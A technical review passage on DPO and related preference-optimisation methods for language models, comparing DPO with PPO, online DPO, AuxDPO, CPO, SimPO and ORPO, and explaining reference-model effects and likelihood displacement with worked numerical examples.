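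Xu and colleagues also tested the effect of a mismatch between model and data by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. When DPO started from a general SFT model, the trained model gave safe responses 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised this to 71.8%, though that step also taught safe behaviour directly. PPO reached 99.5% from the general SFT model.

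### What makes a pair informative

A developer who builds a dataset can spend money on better chosen responses or on a clearer contrast within each pair. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, start with a formula for what DPO learns from any given mixture. Suppose the chosen responses come from a distribution π_w and the rejected ones, independently, from π_l. DPO's ideal policy is then proportional to

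π_ref(y | x) × (π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^(1/β)

The formula does not depend on the Bradley–Terry model. DPO's loss trains a classifier to recognise which of two responses was chosen, and the best classifier compares them by how much more common each is among chosen responses than among rejected ones.

The exponent magnifies small differences, as it does with response length. Suppose 60% of chosen responses contain a worked example, compared with 40% of rejected responses and 40% of the reference model's own, and nothing else differs. With β at 1, the ideal policy includes a worked example 60% of the time, as often as the chosen responses do. With β at 0.1, it does so 99.95% of the time. At the usual settings, then, DPO's target goes well beyond the chosen responses in whatever direction the pairs differ.

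In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) produced this effect deliberately. Llama 3.2 3B initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. After they trained it with DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two, the average rose to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. SFT on the same chosen responses lowered the average from 5.9 to 4.4. DPO lowered it to 1.1 when the pairs were reversed and left it almost unchanged when both responses had the same number of headings. The model learned from the pairs whether to use more or fewer headings, but had no way to learn how many to use.

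The same mechanism can improve general ability. Geng and colleagues started from the 8-billion-parameter SFT model behind Tülu 3, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. They took every chosen response from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, which was about as capable as the model in training, and every rejected response from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, without judging individual pairs. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the official Tülu 3 data, which used responses from much larger models and GPT-4o labels that cost about $10,000. Even pairs from the 1.5- and 0.5-billion-parameter models raised the average to 59.3, although the better of the two scored only 45.8.

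To find out how much the two responses need to differ in quality, Geng and colleagues trained on responses from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate their quality from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average quality gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen responses also helped, but only until they were about as good as the trained model's own. Training did harm in two pairings, where the 72-billion-parameter model's responses were preferred to those of the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models. In these pairings, both responses were much better than what the trained model would write, and training made both less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was unlearning good behaviour.

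Pan and colleagues reached a different conclusion with the same starting model. They used a reward model to score several responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and sorted them into five quality levels. Replacing a good rejected response with the worst one raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.6 to 36.5 when the chosen response was always the best. Improving the chosen response from low quality to the best raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5 when the rejected response was always the worst. But this also widened the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so they built further datasets to separate the two effects. Better chosen responses at a nearly constant gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points, while a wider gap with identical chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4.

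They also report a gain of 3.0 to 4.6 points from wider gaps when quality was supposedly held constant. But the chosen responses in that comparison also improved, by 0.6 to 1.4 points on the reward model's scale, so the smaller figures are more reliable.

Thresholds in response quality, and in the gap between chosen and rejected responses, could explain most of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues' low-quality chosen responses may have been worse than the model's own, and Geng and colleagues also found that quality matters in that case. Pan and colleagues' narrowest gaps may already have been wide enough that widening them further made little difference. This is only a plausible reading, because the teams measured quality on different scales, but it fits one of the results. Geng and colleagues' weak pairs brought the model to 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, almost the same score that Pan and colleagues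 got from their best responses. Pan and colleagues' view that a model is unlikely to end up much better than its chosen responses looks too pessimistic.

### Sampling fresh responses during training

Online DPO replaces the fixed dataset with pairs that the model generates as it learns. A typical round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model, a language model judge or a person compares them, and the developer keeps a better and a worse one.
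3. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, often with a frozen copy of the policy from the start of the round as the reference model.
4. The new policy writes the responses for the next round.

Researchers often call the method iterative when each round covers a whole dataset and online when the model generates new responses every few training steps, but usage varies.

Replacing the reference model each round weakens the effect of β. In the ideal case, each round multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/β) before rescaling, so three rounds with the same reward multiply it by exp(3r/β). Three rounds at β = 0.1 therefore have the same target as one round at β = 0.033. Kim and colleagues find this pattern in a simplified model where prompts are vectors and responses are single numbers. In this model, the policy converges on the right answer and its randomness shrinks towards zero. Their analysis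 assumes a correct reward, and if a reward model is biased, repeated rounds amplify the bias too.

They also tried the approach on the Tülu 3 SFT model. They trained one version on the original UltraFeedback pairs. For a second version, they replaced each chosen response with the one a reward model scored highest among several samples from the SFT model. For a third, they repeated this with samples from the second version. The second version won 52.7% of comparisons with the first, and the third won 52.1% against the second and 58.6% against the first. If win rates followed the Bradley–Terry model, the first two figures would imply that the third version beats the first about 55% of the time, so small differences here deserve little weight. The experiment also changed two things at once, because the new chosen responses were both on-policy and selected for high reward.

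Pan and colleagues studied a narrower case where the chosen responses stay fixed and the model generates new rejected ones during training. They prove that with a small β, this is almost the same as SFT on the chosen responses. When a model samples from itself, pushing down every sample with equal weight has no effect on average, because likely responses come up more often but each is pushed down proportionally less. At small β, DPO gives every pair a weight close to one half, so the rejected responses' contribution to the gradient averages to nearly zero. In their test on UltraFeedback, this form of online DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 for SFT, and the two differed by less than one point on the four other benchmarks.

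Adding 10% on-policy data (responses sampled from the model being trained) to a fixed dataset with high-quality chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4, and adding 20% raised it to 39.2. With low-quality chosen responses, the gain was only about two points. The benefit did not extend to TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, where the score fell by about two points in the high-quality case.

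Fresh samples can be useful even if nobody labels them. Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) keeps the fixed pairs and DPO's loss but adds a KL penalty measured on the model's own responses, which addresses the gap shown in the three-response example. On Reddit summaries, HyPO raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut its KL divergence from 69 to 49. A 1.4-billion-parameter model gained about four percentage points. Since HyPO adds no preference information, the gain must come from controlling what the model does outside the labelled pairs. PPO still achieved a higher win rate in earlier work with a similar set-up.

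### DPO against PPO

PPO differs from DPO in using fresh responses, a separate reward model and a different loss. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the complete methods on a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model, using the same five preference datasets. PPO did better with every dataset, but by an average of only 0.7 points across 11 benchmarks. It led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. PPO-trained models were also much more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain part of the lead in reasoning.

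The data mattered far more, with DPO's average score ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. The best results came from UltraFeedback, when the researchers averaged its ratings of separate qualities instead of using one overall score. Their further tests suggest that this kind of labelling matters more than the quality of the models that wrote the responses. This is closer to Geng and colleagues' view than to Pan and colleagues'.

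Xu and colleagues included iterative DPO, which helps to separate fresh sampling from the rest of PPO. They used Llama 2 7B for dialogue and safety, and Code Llama 34B for programming competitions:

| Method | Dialogue reward | Safe responses | Helpfulness on safety data | Competition problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 52.1% | −2.12 | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.611 | 95.8% | −2.86 | 0.0% |
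| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 99.9% | −2.96 | 3.2% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 99.5% | +1.69 | 22.4% |

The dialogue scores come from a reward model that the researchers did not use in training. On these scores, iterative DPO closed about 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO, which suggests that most of PPO's advantage came from scoring fresh responses rather than from its loss. On the safety data, fresh responses made the model safer but no more helpful.

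Fresh sampling alone does not seem to explain the results on programming. On another set of programming problems, iterative DPO had almost perfect labels from test cases but still did worse than SFT at all three model sizes. One possible reason is that pairs discard information. If a model's five attempts at a problem all failed, they yielded no useful pair, so Xu and colleagues had to substitute a correct solution from the dataset, which the model might never have written. DPO's score of zero on the competition problems probably also reflects a training failure, since the model was writing meaningless fragments of code.

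These results also depend on how well each method was tuned. Without three changes to the training procedure, including a larger batch size, PPO solved 18.0% of introductory problems in the second programming dataset, compared with 38.6% for SFT. With them, it solved 44.4%. A developer with less time or experience could easily have concluded that PPO was the worse method, and DPO might also have improved with similar effort.

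Other research from 2024 supports using fresh samples from the model. Song and colleagues report that Tang and colleagues tested several explanations for the advantage of online methods and concluded that on-policy sampling was indispensable. Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh samples and a contrastive loss like DPO's have separate benefits, which would favour combining them.

The separate reward model may also contribute, since it handled paraphrases better than the implicit reward in the comparison by Razin and colleagues. This helps PPO whenever the policy phrases an answer in a new way. DPO's implicit reward is computed from the policy itself, so if it misjudges a new phrasing, the model also produces that phrasing too often or too rarely. Developers who run online DPO with an explicit reward model get part of the same benefit.

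A better reward model does not always produce a much better policy, however. Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same data. The policy's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems rose from 53% to 58%, but its overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8.

PPO may also benefit because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. A reward model can learn from the labels to judge answers, and reinforcement learning can then search for responses that the reward model scores highly. This works only if the policy sometimes produces a good response, which the model in Razin and colleagues' route-finding experiment never did.

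### DPO in current training pipelines

DPO now tends to be one of several training stages. Lambert describes four model families from the second half of 2025 that used it. SmolLM3 (July) and Olmo 3 (November) applied DPO after SFT to responses that included the model's written reasoning. Following Geng and colleagues, Olmo 3 also used model size instead of human judgement to determine preferences, pairing chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter version.

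The other two differ more from the original method. Liquid AI trained LFM2 on partly fresh data with a version of DPO that adjusts for response length, then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. For Nemotron 3, Nvidia combined DPO with a loss for classifying single responses as good or bad, and scored the data with a reward model that writes out its evaluations.

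Lambert says DPO comes up infrequently at the frontier, where most laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can achieve better results. He suspects DPO helps most when a model has learned from a mixture of many teacher models, as Olmo has. Reasoning models rely mainly on reinforcement learning, and Lambert writes in his RLHF textbook that he expects the infrastructure built for them to make reinforcement learning more attractive for preference training too. DPO's remaining advantage is that a team can quickly change the data, retrain and compare results, which is valuable when the choice of data can matter more than the choice of algorithm.

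## The reference model and the limits of what the network can represent

DPO's loss rewards increasing the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. Training can therefore fit a label well and still leave the rejected response more likely than the preferred one. The derivation also assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution, which no real network can. Either problem can affect the result even with unlimited, accurate labels.

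### Learning a pair without reversing its order

In 2024, Chen and colleagues measured the effect of the starting point using ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response is at least as likely as the rejected one. They tested four preference-trained models with 7 billion parameters, including Zephyr and Tülu 2, which used DPO. On one validation set, the models ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly, partly because the chosen responses tend to be longer. When they used the average log probability per token instead, accuracy was still only 53% to 54%.

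To see how much better the models could have done, Chen and colleagues calculated the ranking accuracy of DPO's ideal policy from the share of raters who preferred each response. For most of the models, the ideal accuracy was above 95% at a typical β, with or without the length adjustment. This estimate is probably too high, because they set the share just below one whenever all the raters of a pair agreed, even though a few people can easily agree by chance.

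Still, the gap is large, and the loss function helps to explain it. Let c be the reference model's log probability for the rejected response minus its log probability for the chosen one. The policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on that pair has fallen to

−log σ(βc)

With β at 0.1, this threshold is 0.69 when c is 0, which is also the loss at the start of training. It falls to 0.13 when c is 20 and to 0.007 when c is 50. A gap of 50 is not extreme for whole responses, whose log probabilities are often −100 or lower.

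Chen and colleagues then trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. When the validation loss was at its lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mainly because the margin grew on pairs already ranked correctly.

Low ranking accuracy shows that DPO leaves much of the reference model's ordering in place, but it is weak evidence that the model behaves badly. Chen and colleagues trained nine versions of Pythia, scaling the reference model's influence on the loss from zero to double its normal strength. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the weights stayed close to the reference model's. When the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. A good 400-token answer also need not have a higher total probability than a bad 50-token answer.

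### When the network cannot represent the reward

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, ask what happens when the policy cannot set the probability of each response independently. In their example, one prompt has three possible responses, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The network has a single weight, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, in that order. The reference model has θ = 0, so each response has a probability of one third and the expected reward is 2.

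Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. The implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, plus a shared constant, so the third response's reward is always midway between the other two. The true rewards do not have this pattern. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves the general condition for networks like this one, whose log probabilities are linear in the weights apart from normalisation. Such a network can represent the best policy if and only if the reward is linear in the network's features, up to a constant for each prompt.

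Suppose the data compare only the first and third responses. Their true rewards differ by 1 and their implicit rewards differ by βθ, so DPO's loss is lowest at θ = 1/β. If β is 2, θ is 0.5 and the probabilities become 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31. The probability of the best response has fallen by almost half and the expected reward has dropped from 2 to 1.88, even though the labels and the optimisation were perfect.

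RLHF could not produce a policy with a lower expected reward than the reference model if it had the true rewards and optimised its objective fully. The reference model has an expected reward of 2 and no KL penalty, so any policy with a lower expected reward would score worse on that objective.

Other mixtures of pairs give quite different results. All the rows below use β = 2:

| Pairs in the data | θ | Probability of the best response | Expected reward | Expected reward minus KL penalty |
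|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and third only | 0.50 | 0.19 | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| First and second only | −0.25 | 0.42 | 2.09 | 2.05 |
| Second and third only | −1.00 | 0.67 | 2.42 | 1.89 |
| All three, equally often | −0.21 | 0.41 | 2.08 | 2.05 |
| Optimum of the RLHF objective | −0.33 | 0.45 | 2.13 | 2.06 |

If the data compare only the second and third responses, the policy moves in the right direction but much too far, and scores worse on the RLHF objective than the reference model.

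The failure in the first row can occur even when the data include all three pairs. DPO moves θ the wrong way if the first–third pair is more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the others. A policy that could set each probability freely would fit all three comparisons exactly, whatever their proportions.

Gopalan and colleagues prove that this dependence on the mixture is general. DPO selects the implicit rewards, among those the network can express, whose predicted preferences are closest to the true preferences. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. This projects the true reward onto the set of expressible rewards. The weights affect the projection only if the true reward is outside this set, in which case the closest fit to the preferences may be a poor policy. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) raises the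 same concern about its own, more flexible method, whose objective could be nearly flat or have several maxima far apart if the network is limited.

This problem is separate from poor coverage and from the problem Wills and colleagues study, in which no set of scores fits people's preferences. The reference model in the example gives every response a probability of one third, which easily meets the global coverage condition. But the guarantee Song and colleagues proved under that condition also requires an accurate implicit reward, which this network cannot produce.

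The one-weight example proves that the failure is possible, but a language model has billions of weights and can fit most of its training pairs. It still has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so changing the probability of one response must change the probabilities of many others. In a large network, these side effects may help more than they harm. The example also gives RLHF an exact reward, whereas a real reward model is a limited network trained on the same uneven data.

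### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a trainable number to the implicit reward of each response in the data. These auxiliary values can absorb the part of the true reward that the network cannot express. Without a restriction, they could absorb all of it and the network would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only values that would not change the direction in which RLHF first moves the weights away from the reference model:

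average of [ δ(x, y) × ∇ log π_ref(y | x) ] = 0

Here δ(x, y) is the auxiliary value, and the average is over prompts and the reference model's responses.

In the three-response example, this means that the first and second responses must have the same auxiliary value. With β at 2 and θ at −0.25, the implicit rewards are −0.5, 0.5 and 0. Adding an auxiliary value of 1.5 to the first two gives 1, 2 and 0, which match the true rewards apart from a constant. AuxDPO then fits every comparison exactly, so it no longer matters how often each pair appears in the data. The resulting θ is close to the RLHF optimum of −0.33, and the approximation improves as β grows. But AuxDPO still needs the other comparisons, because if the data contain only the first–third pair, any θ fits equally well once the auxiliary values adjust.

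For language models, AuxDPO uses two auxiliary values per preference pair and replaces the strict condition with a penalty for violating it. Gopalan and colleagues trained three models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. After AuxDPO training on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39.3% of the questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before either kind of training. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, the scores were 52.0% for AuxDPO and 46.6% for DPO. AuxDPO also ranked existing pairs better than DPO did with all three models, although IPO beat it in one test.

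The gains are large, but it is doubtful that the theory explains them. As Gopalan and colleagues note, a network typically has far more weights than the data have pairs. The gradients of the training responses are then probably linearly independent, and if they are, the strict condition forces every auxiliary value to zero. The auxiliary values would have an effect only because the penalty allows small violations of this condition, and they might help just by letting the network ignore pairs that are hard to fit. A network of that size can also match almost any rewards on its own training pairs, at least for small changes in its weights. The experiments did not include RLHF, so they do not test the claim that AuxDPO moves a policy towards the RLHF solution.

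### Whether the equivalence with RLHF depends on the reference model

Yang and colleagues make a stronger claim about the reference model. They argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the RLHF-optimal policy makes the chosen response more likely than the rejected one in every pair. In terms of c, the reference model's log-probability lead for the rejected response, the condition is

c < (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) / β

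When the condition fails, they say, the two methods "optimize fundamentally different objectives".

The claim is easy to check when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Let p be the share of people who prefer the chosen response and m the difference in implicit reward. DPO's average loss on the pair is

−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

This is lowest when m = log(p / (1 − p)), which under the Bradley–Terry model is the true reward gap. A policy that can represent these values therefore has the same log ratio of chosen to rejected as the RLHF optimum, which is the reward gap divided by β, minus c. This holds whether the log ratio is positive or negative. Suppose c is 20, β is 0.1 and the reward gap is 1. The optimal log ratio is then −10 under both methods, which still strongly favours the rejected response, so neither optimum is guaranteed to favour the response people prefer.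 Yang and colleagues' condition fails here, but the equivalence holds. They acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO is valid regardless of the log ratio's sign.

Their proof of the stronger claim starts from the RLHF optimum, makes the chosen response slightly more likely and shows that DPO's loss falls. But the loss in the proof includes only labels that favour the chosen response. If the labels were in their true proportions, those favouring the other response would cancel the gain. The same step would also lower this one-sided loss on a pair that meets the condition, so the proof does not show that the condition matters.

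Real datasets usually have one-sided labels because most pairs are labelled only once. When a pair's labels appear unanimous, neither DPO nor a reward model has a finite optimum. The two methods then differ in practice because of regularisation and early stopping, whether or not the reference model ranks the pair correctly.

The reference model does affect how far training gets before it stops. DPO weights each update by the policy's margin relative to the reference model's, as *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) also observes. The weight starts at 0.5 and falls to σ(−βc) by the time the policy makes the two responses equally likely. With β at 0.1, that is 0.12 when c is 20 and 0.009 when c is 47. Yang and colleagues are right that a policy can stall when the loss is already low but the rejected response is still more likely. This fits Chen and colleagues'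 finding that DPO reversed so few pairs.

They estimate that 45.5% of pairs violate their condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1. The estimate depends on an average reward gap of only 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, such a gap means people choose the better response 50.5% of the time, which seems implausibly low. If people typically chose it 88% of the time, the gap would be 2. About 30% of pairs would then violate the condition, assuming the reference model's leads are roughly normally distributed. Some of those pairs would violate it mainly because the chosen response is longer.

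### Constrained preference optimisation

A developer may still want the policy to favour the chosen response, even where the RLHF objective does not. Yang and colleagues' constrained preference optimisation (CPO) adds γ times the average log ratio of chosen to rejected responses to the RLHF objective. (An older method, contrastive preference optimisation, has the same abbreviation.) The resulting loss is

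−log σ( m − γ × [ 1/π_ref(y_w | x) + 1/π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

The subtracted term is a margin that the difference in implicit reward must exceed. If γ is large enough, the ideal policy favours the chosen response in every pair, even when the label is wrong or people are almost evenly split. CPO therefore follows the labels more closely but reflects the strength of people's preferences less accurately.

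As written, the formula would be unusable for long responses, because their total probabilities are so small that dividing by them gives a margin that is far too large. The main experiments used γ = 0.25, so they presumably used a rescaled probability, such as an average per token.

On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the method did slightly better than the alternatives:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
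|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| DPO | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| SimPO | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| CPO | 26.6% | 32.6% |

On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, CPO's 90% confidence interval does not overlap with DPO's, but it does overlap with that of SimPO, a method without a reference model.

Yang and colleagues also deliberately damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. Models then trained on the remaining data scored between 15.5% and 17.2% on AlpacaEval 2 with DPO, and between 24.3% and 27.6% with CPO. These runs used a newer judge, under which CPO scored 34.0% with an undamaged reference model. The damage therefore lowered CPO's score too, but CPO still clearly outperformed DPO.

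A further comparison used DPO with the reference model's log ratio set to zero wherever it favoured the rejected response. This version scored 23.9%, while CPO scored 34.0% under the same judge. CPO's extra margin must therefore do more than cancel the reference model's mistakes.

The paper also derives a stricter version, with a separate margin for each pair, but reports no experiments on it. When the reference model clearly favours the rejected response, this margin almost exactly cancels the reference model's contribution. The stricter version then in effect requires the chosen response to be more likely than the rejected one by a fixed amount, which is close to having no reference model.

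### Training without a reference model

SLiC-HF and RRHF had already done without a reference model in their losses. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, revived the idea after finding that DPO's reward often disagrees with the probabilities that guide generation. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the chosen response had a lower average log probability per token than the rejected one. SimPO trains on that average directly:

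−log σ( (β / |y_w|) log π_θ(y_w | x) − (β / |y_l|) log π_θ(y_l | x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, and γ is a fixed target margin. Good values are between 2 and 2.5 for β and between 0.5 and 1.5 for γ, so neither is comparable to the parameter with the same name in DPO or CPO. With β at 2 and γ at 1, the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred passes 50% when the geometric mean of its token probabilities is 1.65 times that of the rejected response.

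SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 in four set-ups with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In one Mistral set-up, removing the margin from SimPO's loss lowered the score from 21.5% to 16.8%, while removing the division by length lowered it to 11.9% and led to long, repetitive text. Yang and colleagues later found a lead over DPO of only 0.8 points, so the size of SimPO's advantage depends heavily on the set-up.

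Without a reference model, SimPO has no explicit limit on how far the policy drifts. Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the starting model stayed fairly small anyway. They credit a low learning rate, varied data and the tendency of language models to keep what they know. They also warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model's text degenerates.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show that the core of SimPO can be derived in a similar way to DPO, although Yang and colleagues describe SimPO as a heuristic that does not come from any RLHF objective. The derivation replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. The best policy is then proportional to exp(r(x, y) / α), where α is the weight on the bonus, and the partition function cancels as it does in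 DPO. The derivation does not include SimPO's division by length or its margin. In effect, the entropy bonus pulls the policy towards a uniform distribution over all strings of tokens, most of which are gibberish, instead of towards a model that already writes sensible text.

They then tested the entropy bonus in online reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries. At a learning rate where RLHF with a KL penalty worked well, models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters all over-optimised the reward. Even at learning rates 10 and 20 times lower, the 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its SFT starting point. The smallest model improved at a low learning rate, but it did about as well without the bonus. They ran each configuration only once. The results suggest that SimPO is stable because of its fixed data, its margin and cautious training, and a developer who switches to fresh samples gives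 up the fixed data.

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) uses the chosen responses as its anchor. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model on chosen responses alone and found that the rejected ones became more likely too. They therefore added a penalty to the SFT loss. Let P(y | x) be the geometric average of a response's token probabilities, and let odds(y) = P(y | x) / (1 − P(y | x)). The loss is

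(SFT loss on y_w) − λ log σ( log( odds(y_w) / odds(y_l) ) )

If P is 0.6 for the chosen response and 0.5 for the rejected one, the odds are 1.5 and 1. The SFT loss is 0.51 per token, and the penalty is also 0.51 before it is multiplied by λ. With λ at 0.1, as in the main Mistral experiments, the penalty adds only 0.05, so most of the loss comes from imitating the chosen response.

ORPO combines SFT and preference training in one stage, which saves time and memory. Hong and colleagues reported AlpacaEval 2 scores of 11.3% and 12.2% for two Mistral models, slightly above the 11.0% of Zephyr, which had separate SFT and DPO stages. But their DPO baselines were weak, and one produced text they could not evaluate. When Meng and colleagues tuned both methods and started them from the same SFT models, DPO scored higher in all four set-ups, by 0.4 to 11.8 points. ORPO also lacks DPO's β, which controls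 how far the trained model moves from the starting model. And because ORPO mostly imitates the chosen responses, it is probably a poor choice for pairs like those of Geng and colleagues, where both responses came from weak models and the useful information was in the difference between them.

Neither method removes the limits on what the network can represent. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, the reference model gives all three responses the same probability, so it has no effect on the loss, and DPO would reach the same wrong answer without it.

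## Why the preferred response can become less likely

For each pair, DPO's loss depends only on how much the chosen response's log probability has changed relative to the rejected one's. Suppose the reference model gives both responses a probability of 0.10, and training lowers the chosen one to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.001. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52, even though the model is now half as likely to give the preferred response. The combined probability of the two responses has fallen from 0.20 to 0.051. The other 0.149 has gone to other responses, and the loss is the same whichever responses those are.

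Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the average log probability of the chosen responses even as training reduces the loss. Many research groups have seen it. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a run on 100 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data in which the average log probability fell from −247 to −308 for the chosen responses and from −259 to −437 for the rejected ones. The run trained GPT-2 Medium, a small and old model, for 1,000 passes through the data, but the average for the chosen responses had already fallen by 33 by the hundredth pass.

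A log probability of −247 is a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁷, so the model had almost no chance of producing that exact response anyway. The fall matters only if similar responses that the model does produce also become less likely.

Sometimes the chosen response should become less likely. In the three-response example used to derive DPO, people choose A over C 73% of the time, yet the best policy lowers A's probability from 0.50 to 0.36 because B is better than both. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

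Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, explain why the loss allows either outcome. They take the RLHF objective and apply the KL penalty only to the responses in the dataset. For those responses, the best policy then satisfies

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) = exp( (r(x, y) − k(x)) / β − 1 )

where k(x) is at least as large as the reward of any response outside the data. Both k(x) and the 1 cancel when two responses to the same prompt are compared, which leaves exactly DPO's loss. If some response outside the data is at least as good as the chosen one, the exponent is −1 or lower, so the chosen response drops to at most 37% of its original probability. But the same loss also follows from the full RLHF objective, whose optimum need not lower the chosen response. The proof therefore shows that the loss permits the fall, and the reason training actually produces it has to come from the network.

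### One-word answers

Razin and colleagues looked for the simplest setting in which displacement occurs. Each prompt was a statement, and the model had to answer in one token whether it agreed. After SFT on the preferred answers, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt and one pair of answers, and repeated this with ten different prompts. The table gives the largest average drop in the preferred answer's probability during training.

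| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and "No" after a space |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
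| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the preferred and rejected answers were opposites, the probability that the preferred answer lost mostly went to the same answer with different capitals or spacing, which is harmless. When the two meant nearly the same thing, much of it could go to the opposite answer. For example, training a model to say "No" instead of "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes".

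Earlier explanations for displacement were long responses, interference between training pairs, and the SFT stage. None of these is necessary, because displacement occurred in training on a single pair with one token per response, and it also occurred without SFT. It occurred with IPO too.

The explanation lies in the model's last layer. By that point the network has summarised the text so far in a vector h. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, and the token's score is the inner product of that vector with h. A softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. For a one-token pair, a DPO step moves h in the direction

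(vector of the chosen token) − (vector of the rejected token)

and raises the score of every token whose vector points that way.

An example with invented vectors shows how this can favour "Yes". Each vector has two numbers, the first measuring negativity and the second emphasis. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (2, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0), so the step from "Never" to "No" is (−1, −1). Adding this step to h lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 3, but raises that of "Yes" by 1. If the three tokens started with probabilities of 0.65, 0.05 and 0.30, they end with 0.23, 0.002 and 0.77. DPO's loss on the pair falls even though "No" has become less likely, because the probability of "Never" has shrunk by a larger factor. "Yes" gains because "Never" is roughly a stronger "No", so moving away from "Never" also means moving towards "Yes".

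If the network could set each token's score independently, the chosen token in such a pair would always become more likely. The displacement happens because the tokens' scores all depend on the same vector h, which is a small example of the limited capacity that Gopalan and colleagues studied.

### Similar pairs and lost refusals

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues prove that displacement also depends on the vectors the network computes along the way. They simplify the mathematics by treating those vectors as directly trainable, and they analyse the direction of change at one moment, not over a whole training run. The result suggests a measure of how similar two responses look to the model, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

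CHES = S_w · S_l − |S_w|²

S_w is the sum of the vectors h from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and S_l is the same sum for the rejected one. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability.

They tested this by scoring every pair in UltraFeedback and training three models on separate groups of 512 pairs, taken from the lowest scores, the highest and three points in between. The higher a group's scores, the more the likelihood of its chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, a measure Pal and colleagues proposed earlier in 2024, did not predict displacement.

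CHES also depends on response length. The vectors h almost always have positive inner products with one another, so a long rejected response tends to raise the score whatever it contains. Razin and colleagues therefore divide by the response lengths when they use the score to select training data.

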